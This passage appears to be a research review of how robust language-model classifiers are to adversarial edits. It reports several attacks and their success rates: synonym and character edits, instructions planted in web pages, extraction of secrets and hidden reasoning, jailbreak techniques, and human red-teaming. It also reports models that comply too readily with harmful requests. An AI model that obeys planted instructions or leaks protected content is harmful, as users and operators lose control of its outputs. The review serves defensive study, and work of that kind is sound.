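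*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that choose from a fixed set of answers. Its main target was Jev, a commercial language model that returns a probability, an option or a rating instead of text, and that companies use for tasks such as screening prompts. The benchmark has 862 questions, and the attacker can query Jev repeatedly to improve each edit. The table shows how often different edits turned a correct decision into a wrong one.

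| Edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (same request sent again) | 0.17% |
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 8.0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.1% |
| Changing characters within words | 24.1% |
| Adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |

So synonyms still work occasionally, and character changes work more often. Successful attacks took a median of 109 queries with synonyms and 578 with character changes. Hu and colleagues tried the same edits on eight open models, where synonyms changed 3.2% to 10.4% of correct decisions and character changes 6.7% to 12.7%. These percentages are lower bounds because the edits were optimised against Jev rather than these models.

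The low figure for synonyms depends heavily on which edits count. Hu and colleagues discarded edits that language models judged to have changed the correct answer. Without this check, attacks on Jev would have succeeded 27.5% of the time with synonyms and 41.2% with character changes. This supports the earlier complaint that many substitution attacks alter the meaning of the text. However, Hu and colleagues checked edits that fooled a model more strictly than those that didn't, which may have made the final rates too low. The strict check agreed with another language model's judgements in only 74% of 50 sample cases.

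Even the unfiltered 27.5% is well below the 77% success rate for BERT, calculated from the fall from 84.2% to 19.5% in the study by Singh and colleagues. Newer models are probably more resistant to synonym swaps, but the texts and the rules for choosing replacements differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

None of this shows that reasoning protects a classifier. Jev writes nothing before its decision, so it provides no rationale to test. The closest comparison in the benchmark is between two versions of an open model called StartLux, one that answers immediately and one with added reasoning. Synonyms changed 3.3% of the immediate version's correct decisions and 4.5% of the reasoning version's, while character changes succeeded 10.0% and 8.2% of the time. These differences are small and point in opposite directions. The reasoning version had also received further reinforcement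 learning. The edits were optimised against Jev, so an attack aimed at either StartLux version could give a different result.

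## Does writing an explanation help fine-tuned and prompted models?

Writing explanations has made some language models, mostly large ones, less reliant on shortcuts, but the experiments provide little evidence about attacks. The main studies, from 2022 to 2025, tested models on fixed sets of difficult examples or on ordinary text. None searched for edits that would fool the models it tested, and newer models have since replaced them all.

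A free-text classifier can explain before or after it gives the label. *e-SNLI* (2018), which added human-written explanations to the SNLI sentence pairs, tried both. In its explain-first design, one network wrote an explanation of the sentence pair, and a second network predicted the label from the explanation alone. This hides the input from the predictor, much as an extractive selector does. The later models in this section all give the predictor the full input, so any benefit must come from better features or more computation.

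### Small models that explain after the label

Ross and colleagues fine-tuned six language models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, meaning that they trained the models further on examples of the task. They compared a version of each model trained to output only a label with one trained to output the label and then an explanation. Given the sentences "A couple play in the tide with their young son" and "The family is sitting down for dinner", the second version should output "contradiction" and then explain that the family cannot do both at once.

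They put the explanation last because earlier work had found that this order worked better in fine-tuning. They did not test the other order, so their results show what a model learns from explanations but not whether explaining first helps.

The tests used two kinds of difficult examples. The first kind came from existing collections. HANS contains sentence pairs that share many words, but the overlap does not determine the label. CAD contains pairs that people edited to change the correct label.

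The second kind came from the ordinary test data. Ross and colleagues looked for features that appeared with a label in the training data more often than chance would explain (a z-statistic above 2). They found 3,496 in SNLI, including individual words and high overlap between the two sentences. They counted an example as hard if its features pointed to the wrong label and easy if they pointed to the right one.

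With few training examples, explanations helped the BART and GPT-2 models on SNLI. With more training examples, explanations made all but the larger BART model worse on the hard examples and widened the gap between easy and hard ones. Explanations made both T5 models worse on HANS regardless of the amount of training data, though the larger one improved on some other measures.

The gains were small even where explanations helped. The table shows results for the larger BART model, trained on 1,000 examples. The last two columns give the change from the label-only version in percentage points.

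| Test | Label only | Correct explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| CAD | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Hard SNLI examples | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

The gain on ordinary examples is about half the gain on hard ones, so only part of the hard-example gain reflects less reliance on shortcuts. The standard error of the hard-example gain is 0.9 points. The model performed at chance on HANS with or without explanations.

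The shuffled explanations came from other training examples, so they no longer explained anything. They lowered every score except the one on HANS. If explanations helped only by giving the model an extra task that discouraged overfitting, shuffled ones should have helped too.

The second task was answering commonsense questions such as "Where would you get a dog if you do not have one?", each with five possible answers. Most gains on the hard questions were no larger than the standard errors. The type of explanation mattered here too. In one test with 1,000 training examples, explaining why the right answer was right raised accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points. Shortening the explanations of wrong answers did not turn the loss into a gain.

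### Larger models that explain before the label

Ludan and colleagues had models write the explanation before the label, and they added the shortcuts to the training data themselves. In one of their examples, every offensive post in the training data mentions a username, and no inoffensive post does. A model can then get every training example right by looking for the "@" sign. Each of these training sets had 500 examples with the cue and one label, and 500 with the other label and no cue.

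They then tested the model on 500 ordinary examples in which the cue no longer reliably predicted the label. For comparison, they trained the same model on 1,000 examples without the planted cue and tested it on the same 500. The difference in accuracy is the loss caused by the cue. It isn't a drop under attack, because the test inputs are the same and only the training data differ.

Their main model was the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. The table averages over four planted cues: the length of the text, a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in a group of texts that a separate model classed as similar. Each cell gives accuracy after ordinary training, accuracy after training with the cue, and the drop in accuracy.

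| Task | Label only | Explanation, then label |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE: which sentence makes more sense? | 97.0 → 91.9 (5.1) | 95.6 → 91.7 (3.9) |
| CREAK: is the claim true? | 84.2 → 69.1 (15.1) | 85.0 → 79.1 (6.0) |
| e-SNLI: does one sentence follow from the other? | 91.6 → 71.4 (20.3) | 89.2 → 84.4 (4.9) |
| SBIC: is the post offensive? | 79.0 → 67.9 (11.2) | 75.0 → 70.4 (4.7) |

(The paper's text gives the smaller CREAK loss as 3.8, but its table gives 6.0, which also fits the improvement reported in the abstract. The SBIC averages are about half a point away from the average of the four cues listed above them.)

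The losses shrank on all four tasks, but the differences in accuracy were less uniform. After training with the cue, the explaining model was 13.0 points more accurate on e-SNLI and 10.0 on CREAK. It was only 2.5 points more accurate on SBIC, where its loss was smaller mostly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. On ComVE, it was 0.2 points less accurate.

A small drop in accuracy can be misleading for small models. When BART-base learned e-SNLI from labels alone, the cue cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 55.0%. When it learned to explain first, the cue cut its accuracy only from 46.2% to 44.1%, but the model was less accurate than a coin toss even without the cue. Ludan and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to write useful explanations. After ordinary training, explaining first lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by an average of 13.2 points,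 compared with 1.75 for the largest version.

In another experiment, they gave each training example an explanation from a different example with the same label. Averaged over CREAK and e-SNLI with three of the cues, this raised accuracy by 2.9 points over training on labels alone, compared with 10.3 for the correct explanations. As in the BART experiment, most of the benefit depended on explanations that fit their examples. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote with access to the correct label also helped, with gains of 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human-written ones.

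Another experiment tests writing explanations without training on them. Ludan and colleagues took the GPT-3 models fine-tuned on e-SNLI labels with a planted cue, and added to the prompt ten solved examples that lacked the misleading correlation. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8% when the examples had labels alone, but only to 74.4% when they had explanations before the labels, so that the model explained before answering. This suggests that fine-tuning on explanations helped mainly because the models learned from them, not because they wrote them at test time. However, a model trained to give only labels may write poor explanations. Making the explanation-trained model answer immediately would be a more informative test.

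### Why the two fine-tuning studies differ

Model size accounts for part of the disagreement. Ross and colleagues found that larger models within a family generally benefited more from explanations, and Ludan and colleagues found the same among four sizes of GPT-3. Ross and colleagues' largest model had less than a third as many parameters as Ludan and colleagues' smallest GPT-3 model.

The cues were also very different. A planted cue predicted the label perfectly in training. When Ludan and colleagues weakened one of the e-SNLI cues, explanations improved accuracy only if the correlation between cue and label was above about 0.8. Natural cues are usually far weaker by this measure. Suppose that a word appears in 1% of sentence pairs, always in contradictions, and that a third of all pairs are contradictions. The correlation between the word and the label is then only

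√[(0.01 × 0.67) / (0.99 × 0.33)] ≈ 0.14.

SNLI has thousands of such cues, and together they may matter more than any one of them. Ludan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test many weak cues at once.

The effect of adding training data is harder to reconcile, because it went in opposite directions in the two studies. Ludan and colleagues mostly used 1,000 examples, the amount at which Ross and colleagues found the most benefit from explanations. But when Ludan and colleagues tested two of the planted cues on ComVE and SBIC, label-only training was 1.0 point better on average with 1,000 examples, and training with explanations was 8.4 points better with 4,000. Ross and colleagues used up to 100,000 examples and found that the benefit of explanations tended to shrink or reverse as the number grew.

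The kind of cue may explain this. A perfect cue always predicts the label in training, so extra examples only strengthen the model's reliance on it. A natural cue sometimes fails, and a larger dataset contains more of these failures, so the model can learn the cue's limits from labels alone. That would explain why explanations stop helping, but not why they do harm. The harm could arise because learning to write explanations competes with learning the label, as Ludan and colleagues propose.

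These differences make the two results compatible, because explanations help most when the model is large and the shortcut is strong. Neither study trained the same model with both orders of explanation and prediction, or tested a large model on natural cues with plentiful data, so the results don't establish that the order makes no difference.

Other work does not settle whether explaining before predicting improves resistance to attack. *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* (Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2023) used the template "This is {label} because {explanation}" and found improved robustness on altered versions of data for natural language inference, the type of task in SNLI. The label comes first in this template, so some benefit can appear without an explanation before the label. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual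 Reasoning* (2022) compared both orders in prompts, but to measure how useful explanations are in general, not resistance to attack.

### Prompts that contain explained examples

Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains a few solved examples, and the model continues the pattern for a new input. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations in those examples help with difficult inputs. The model writes its own explanation before the label.

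Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and each experiment was repeated four times with different examples. The five models were Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Vicuna 30B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo. The explanations in the examples came from people or from GPT-3.5-turbo, which was given the correct label and explained it. In one version, GPT-3.5-turbo was also given a human-written explanation for each label as a guide.

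The table gives average accuracy. The paper's averages cover eight challenge sets and two ordinary ones, SNLI and QQP (pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing). The paper treats the three rounds of ANLI, one of the challenge sets, as separate sets in these averages.

| Model | Labels only | Human explanations | GPT-3.5, no guide | GPT-3.5 with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
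| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 48.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |

Only the last column improves on labels alone for every model, and the paper bases its claim of "over 6% improvement" on that column. The average gain across the eight challenge sets, counting ANLI once, is 6.5 points. Human explanations helped only two of the five models.

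He and colleagues attribute the difference to the explanations that the models learned to imitate. One test pair was "None of them supported her" and "One of them supported her". Given human explanations, Zephyr generated the explanation that if none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her, which merely rearranges the input. Given the guided GPT-3.5 explanations, it generated the explanation that the two sentences contradict each other. The unguided explanations were instead too long. Asking GPT-3.5-turbo for shorter ones raised Mistral's average from 46.4% to 56.2%.

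As in fine-tuning, the explanations helped only when they matched their examples. When He and colleagues swapped explanations between examples, GPT-3.5-turbo did worse than with no explanations.

Part of the gain comes from better accuracy in general. Guided explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on the seven challenge sets for natural language inference, but they also raised it by 3.5 points on SNLI. Zephyr improved on both, but it was still less accurate on the challenge sets than on SNLI, by 9.9 points when it gave only labels and 10.5 points when it explained first. GPT-3.5-turbo narrowed its gap from 10.5 points to 5.6.

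The choice of examples also affects the gain. On the first round of ANLI, explanations improved GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 12.4 points when the examples came from e-SNLI, but by only 6.1 points when they came from ANLI's own training data. Explanations seem to partly make up for examples that poorly represent the test data.

### Explaining every possible label

*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) extended the method by using solved examples that give an explanation for every possible label, followed by the correct label. At test time, the model writes an explanation for each label and then picks the label with the most valid reasoning.

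The model first draws three explanations, r₁, r₂ and r₃, one for each label, from p(r₁, r₂, r₃ | x), where x is the input. It then chooses the label y that maximises p(y | r₁, r₂, r₃, x). The earlier method draws a single explanation, so a bad first explanation can determine the answer, whereas this method makes the model write at least one alternative.

In one solved example in the prompt, the first sentence describes a press association whose members "consist of more than 300 student publications, online media teams and broadcast programs". The second sentence states that the association has over 300 members. The argument for "entailment" is that the publications, teams and programmes are the members. The argument for "neutral" is that the text gives no exact number, and the argument for "contradiction" is that these are not individual people. The prompt then gives "entailment" as the label.

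Honda and Oka tested five newer models with eight examples per prompt. They used up to 500 test inputs from each set and averaged the results over four selections of examples. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations in the examples. The table shows average results for the challenge sets (HANS, NaN, PISP, ST, PAWS and the three ANLI rounds) and for the ordinary sets (SNLI and QQP). Each cell gives accuracy with labels only, with one explanation, and with an explanation for every label.

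| Model | Challenge sets | Ordinary sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 / 74.5 / 77.2 | 87.3 / 86.4 / 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 / 74.3 / 76.3 | 86.4 / 84.0 / 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 / 71.4 / 75.3 | 84.1 / 83.8 / 82.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 / 72.7 / 74.8 | 83.3 / 85.3 / 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 / 61.4 / 62.0 | 66.9 / 69.9 / 70.1 |

On the challenge sets, models scored an average of 4.2 points higher when they explained every possible label than when they gave only a label. Writing a single explanation raised scores by an average of 1.9 points. But explaining every label lowered accuracy on the ordinary sets for four of the five models. It improves GPT-4o's overall accuracy only if more than about 36% of inputs resemble the challenge sets, and Phi-4's only if more than about 63% do. DeepSeek-R1 8B, which had already been trained to reason at length, gained little from the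 additional explanations.

Much of the benefit doesn't require explained examples. On ANLI, GPT-4o averaged 64.4% over the three rounds with labels only and 70.9% with an explanation for every label. When Honda and Oka kept the examples without explanations but asked the model to think step by step, it reached 68.8%, about two-thirds of the gain. Combining the answers from three sampled chains of thought gave 69.0%. So most of the improvement came from reasoning at test time, but considering each label in turn helped more than sampling extra chains of thought.

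The method also raised GPT-4o's cost per SNLI input from $0.0009 to $0.0043, because the prompt was longer and the model wrote 120 tokens on average instead of 3.

### From shortcuts to attacks

Explaining first would probably help against attacks that exploit shortcuts learned from the training data, though these are only one kind of weakness an attacker can use. If an attacker adds "@AnonymousCookie" to a harmless post, for example, a model that relies less on usernames should resist better. On CREAK, explaining first lowered the average correlation between GPT-3's predictions and the planted cues from 0.54 to 0.23. Ludan and colleagues did not insert cues into test inputs to check whether the model resists such attacks.

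The challenge sets cover a wider range of weaknesses, but most are not attacks on the model under test:

| Challenge set | How its examples were chosen or made |
|---|---|
| HANS | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap |
| ISCS | Examples whose individual words mislead a simple classifier |
| NaN | Sentences with unusual uses of negation |
| PICD | SNLI examples that a classifier got wrong after reading only the second sentence |
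| PISP | Examples that break surface patterns associated with a label |
| ST | Inputs with misspellings, nonsense padding, misleading negation or word overlap |
| ANLI | Examples that people wrote to fool earlier models |
| PAWS | Question pairs with similar words but often different meanings |

ST is the closest to the attacks discussed so far, because nonsense padding is a form of insertion and misspelling is a form of word substitution. Guided explanations raised accuracy on ST by an average of 8.2 points in the study by He and colleagues, and explaining every label raised it by 3.1 points in the later study. These gains are reason to expect some protection against crude edits. But both papers combine the different edits into a single score, and neither gives accuracy on the same inputs before editing, so we don't know how much the edits lowered accuracy.

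ANLI is adversarial in a stronger sense, since its writers kept trying until they fooled a model. In each round, they faced models trained on data from the previous rounds. But they were not targeting the explaining models, and BERT's results under TextFooler showed that an attack's success depends heavily on whether it targets the model being tested.

An attacker who can query the model has another advantage. Let A(x) be the permitted edits of an input x with label y, and let f be the classifier. On a fixed set, the classifier has to be right about one version of each input, chosen in advance. Under an exhaustive search, it has to satisfy

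f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

The second requirement is at least as strict as the first if the fixed version is among the permitted edits. For example, suppose explanations raise accuracy on any one edit from 90% to 95%, and errors on different edits are independent. With 20 attempts per input, the attacker would still succeed 64% of the time, down from 88%. These figures are only an illustration, because real errors are not independent. However, successful synonym attacks on Jev typically took far more than 20 queries.

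Some challenge sets, such as CAD and PAWS, test whether a model is too insensitive to wording, because they contain small changes that alter the correct label. Word-substitution attacks such as TextFooler exploit the opposite fault, oversensitivity, so a model that does better on PAWS could do worse under TextFooler.

The examples that Honda and Oka examined raise a similar doubt about ANLI. In one, the text says that a football player was born in 1953 and played nine professional seasons, and the second sentence claims that he played until he was 52. With a single explanation, GPT-4o answered "neutral" because the text didn't give the dates of his career. With an explanation for each label, it worked out that he would have been playing in 2005 and correctly answered "contradiction". The model drew a better inference from a reliable text, but this doesn't show that it would recognise and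 disregard a sentence added to mislead it.

Explaining every possible label may also increase the risk that an error caused by an attacker spreads from an explanation to the predicted label. The model writes an explanation for each wrong label even without an attack, so an attacker would only need to make one of them more convincing than the explanation for the correct label. *LIREx* (2020) found that a generator given a label was more likely to produce a spurious explanation, because it had to make the explanation fit the label.

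## Does longer reasoning make language models more robust?

Language models trained to reason before answering often become harder to mislead when they reason for longer. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with a clear rule to ignore the attacker's text, and much less comes from ordinary text classification, where the model must work out which text to ignore.

### More reasoning from the same model

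Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. They varied how much reasoning they requested, without changing the models' weights, and measured how often attacks succeeded at each combination of reasoning and attacker effort.

The paper's simplest tasks are additions, multiplications and problems from a mathematics benchmark. (The numbers to add or multiply have two digits in the paper's text but four in its captions.) Each prompt contains a marked block of text that the attacker controls and the model must ignore. The attacker wants a specific wrong answer: 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. When the attacker filled the block with examples of the wrong answer, the attack's success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned more, for any fixed number of examples.

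In another task, the model answers a factual question using a web page that contains the answer. The attacker plants instructions in the page for the model to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

One chain of thought shows how reasoning can help. The question was 66 × 53, and the marked block contained 22 examples with the answer 42. The model considered following the pattern, noted that the examples were inside the block it had to ignore, and worked out the correct answer, 3,498.

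More reasoning did not always help:

- **Ambiguous requests.** When an attacker could reword requests for harmful information, more reasoning made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues think that rewording often removed the harmful intent, so that answering no longer broke the model's rules. If so, the attack had changed the correct label, and some of its "successes" were reasonable answers.
- **Altered images.** Attacks on an o1 model that classifies images succeeded 46% of the time, and still succeeded 39% of the time with the most reasoning, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. This is the only classification task in the study.
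- **Very short reasoning.** Some attacks became more successful at first as reasoning increased. To answer with seven times the correct result, for example, the model must first do enough work to follow the attacker's instruction.
- **Unusually long reasoning.** At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs with the longest reasoning than on inputs with the median length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. But difficult inputs could also cause both long reasoning and errors, so this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning did harm.

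An attacker may also be able to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that had this effect, mostly on o1-mini. Asking a model to reason more therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do so on an attacker's inputs.

### Smaller models and visible reasoning

Wu and colleagues found similar gains in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. To control the length of the reasoning, they cut a model off and made it answer if it reached its limit, and added the word "Wait" if it stopped early so that it continued. The table shows how often two of the models behaved correctly with limits of 100 and 16,000 tokens.

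| Task | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore an instruction planted in a document | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Keep a secret contained in the prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Refuse a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

The prompts in the first task told the model not to follow other instructions in the document. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to this rule, which a model is more likely to recognise and apply when it can reason for longer.

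Longer reasoning makes models less robust if the attacker can see the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought contained material the attacker wanted, regardless of the final answer. For the planted instructions, the share of one 14-billion-parameter model's chains without such material fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. For harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

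A simple calculation shows why length matters here. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, whatever came before it, then the probability that a chain of L tokens reveals something is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With p = 0.01%, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

However, this reversal concerns what the reasoning reveals, not whether the answer is correct. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants an instruction usually cares only about the final output, whereas a secret leaks as soon as it appears in visible reasoning. Showing a spam filter's reasoning would not by itself change its labels. It could help a spammer write a better second attempt, but Wu and colleagues didn't test such attacks.

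Hiding the reasoning reduces the risk without removing it. In a public contest, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use software tools while they reason are also vulnerable because a planted instruction can trigger an action before the final answer. In a simulation, one model's resistance to this attack fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Most text classifiers don't use tools, so this weakness matters less for them.

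### When does more reasoning help?

Reasoning about an input helps little if the model has misinterpreted it. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). A model trained on attacked examples should interpret new ones more accurately, which gives it a sounder basis for reasoning.

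Their best test uses two versions of one reasoning model that classifies images. In one version, they retrained the part that processes the image so that small changes to the pixels affected it less. They gave both versions 200 altered images and fixed the number of reasoning tokens. Thousands of tokens produced significant gains only in the retrained version.

For example, in reasoning about an image of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained version mentioned the snout 28 times. The original version mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout and gave the wrong label.

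This comparison isolates the cause well because the same model does the reasoning in each case. But being more robust to begin with didn't always lead to larger gains from longer reasoning. Some other retrained versions started out more accurate under attack and gained little. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already given these versions most of the robustness that reasoning could have added.

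They also compared five other models with and without a chain of thought. Three had no adversarial training. Each cell shows the change when the model reasons first.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 | 31.5 → 37.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | None | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 | 36.5 → 41.0 |
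| Qwen 2.5 72B | None | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 | 44.0 → 49.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 0.0 → −0.5 |

Reasoning raised every model's accuracy under attack. In the three models without adversarial training, it raised accuracy on clean images more, so the drop in accuracy from clean to altered images grew. In the two models with adversarial training, it helped about equally on clean and altered images.

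McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the adversarially trained models benefited significantly under attack. This conclusion depends on their strict threshold of p < 0.01. LLaVA-v1.5 gained 6.5 points, but with p = 0.042 it did not meet that threshold. Each point represents only two images, so the consistent pattern across the five models is better evidence than any single gain.

All of these tests use images. If the hypothesis also holds for text, reasoning should help more against a fluent sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" than against nonsense strings or strange misspellings, because language models are trained on many fluent sentences and can interpret them easily.

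Writing out its reasoning doesn't make a model immune to strong attacks. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that reasons about images in words scored 72.7% on one benchmark. Its score fell to 54.0% under random disturbances and to 10.9% under disturbances optimised with full access to the model.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Reasoning can protect a label only if the label depends on it. One way to check is to put an error into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish. They tested each kind of change to those steps on 100 problems. The table shows how some of the models performed when one calculation in the given steps was wrong.

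| Model | Correct first steps | One wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The smaller models' answers clearly depended on the reasoning steps. In one example, GPT-4o-mini received the incorrect step "42 + 14 = 54", halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

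The larger models' accuracy hardly changed, which could mean they either ignored the steps or checked them. At least some checked them. For example, when one solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash's response noted the mistake and used 33 instead.

Other changes did less damage than a wrong calculation, which lowered accuracy by an average of 18.0 points. Adding a false claim about what the problem's author thinks lowered it by an average of 2.8 points, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it by only 0.4. The result for irrelevant remarks is weak evidence of resistance to insertion attacks, because in the paper's illustration the padded solution already contains the final answer, which made the task easier than resisting a misleading sentence.

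Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found similar resilience in open reasoning models. They disrupted the reasoning in seven ways, and the models usually recovered. Larger models recovered better, and early disruptions did more harm. Expressions of doubt seemed to help with recovery, since paraphrasing the reasoning in a way that suppressed them lowered accuracy. Recovering from some disruptions lengthened the reasoning by more than 200%.

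These results probably overstate how well a model would recover from an adversarial edit. The experimenters damaged the reasoning but left the question intact, so a model could reread the question and find the error. An adversarial edit changes the input, so a model that rereads it to check its reasoning will see the misleading text again.

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead changed the input, inserting odd tokens into questions that were chosen to disrupt the reasoning without changing the answer. In one case, a model correctly answered that three children have 16 balloons, but its reasoning then counted a nonexistent fourth owner and reached 18.

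The study's models gave the answer before the reasoning, so the study can't show whether reasoning first makes an answer more robust. It does show that a correct answer can come with a faulty explanation, just as the attacks on selectors described earlier spoiled the rationale but left the label correct.

The answers were also less robust than the title suggests. Across the five models, 30% to 50% of the questions originally answered correctly ended up with a wrong answer, and another 4% to 14% ended up with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

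*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared the safety decisions of four models with and without reasoning. It sampled 32 responses to each request in each mode and recorded whether most complied or refused. With reasoning, three of the models tended to comply too readily, while the fourth shifted toward refusing. None consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reasoning changed some decisions, but mostly by making a model more or less willing to comply in general. The paper concludes that reasoning in current models largely justifies decisions the model has already reached.

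### Evidence for ordinary text classification

In the arithmetic and web-page tasks used to study longer reasoning, the attacker's text is an instruction that conflicts with the model's task. An attack on an ordinary classifier might instead add a misleading sentence to a beer review. That sentence gives no instruction, and nothing marks it as the attacker's. Zaremba and colleagues say that longer reasoning can help only if the model can separate the parts of a prompt, such as data and instructions. They don't claim that reasoning provides this ability.

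Wu and colleagues' shortest setting still allowed 100 tokens of reasoning, so their comparison also doesn't show how long or short reasoning compares with none. A model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when cut off after 100 tokens, which would make the measured gain from longer reasoning larger than the model's advantage over a classifier that never reasons.

The most useful test would compare one model with reasoning on and off, running a separate word-substitution or insertion attack against each mode. A search for such tests from 2026 found none. The closest evidence on word substitution is the imperfect StartLux comparison described earlier, in which reasoning made no consistent difference.

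*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) is the closest test of whether reasoning helps models resist misleading statements. It gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode. Because the two groups contained different models, this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than switching it on and off in one model would.

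*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared the same weights with and without reasoning. It measured how much written sources influenced three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. Sources with impossible statistics had almost the same influence as valid ones, whether or not the model reasoned first. Sources with nonsensical methods had little influence in either case. Weighing these sources resembles what a classifier does with an inserted sentence, but the study did not search for edits that would change a label.

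Similarly, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that a reasoning mode did not improve the detection of malicious prompts. This task is closer to that of the guard classifiers in the next section.

Finally, a persistent attacker may still succeed even if attacks succeed less often on average. Zaremba and colleagues partly addressed this by applying 35 known techniques for getting around safety rules to each of 60 harmful requests and scoring only the worst 10% of responses. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But the list of techniques was fixed, so an attacker who adapts could succeed more often.

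They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. Afterwards, they tried the successful prompts at the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of reused prompts | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

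The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have fallen from about 9% to 4%, and an attacker with 100 attempts would still succeed about 99% of the time at the highest level. Real attempts are not independent, but on these figures longer reasoning makes attacks require more attempts without preventing them.

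## Do guard classifiers that reason first do better than those that only label?

Neither guard classifiers that reason first nor those that only label consistently score higher overall. In the two main comparisons where both kinds were built from the same base model, reasoning first raised the score by about one point with an 8-billion-parameter model and not at all with a 1-billion-parameter model. Fewer results cover adversarial prompts alone, and those are mixed.

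A guard classifier labels the requests that people send to a language model, or the model's responses, as harmful or harmless. Its inputs are often adversarial because people disguise harmful requests. Researchers have large collections of examples with both labels and written explanations, so they can train the same model with and without the explanations. The studies of longer reasoning mostly lacked this comparison.

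Most studies of guard classifiers report F1 for the harmful class. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags). All F1 scores below are out of 100.

### A small gain in larger models

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled requests and responses. They trained one version to give only labels and another to write its reasoning first. The reasoning in the training data came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which was given the correct labels and told not to mention them. They filtered out reasoning that revealed the labels, repeated itself or ran too long.

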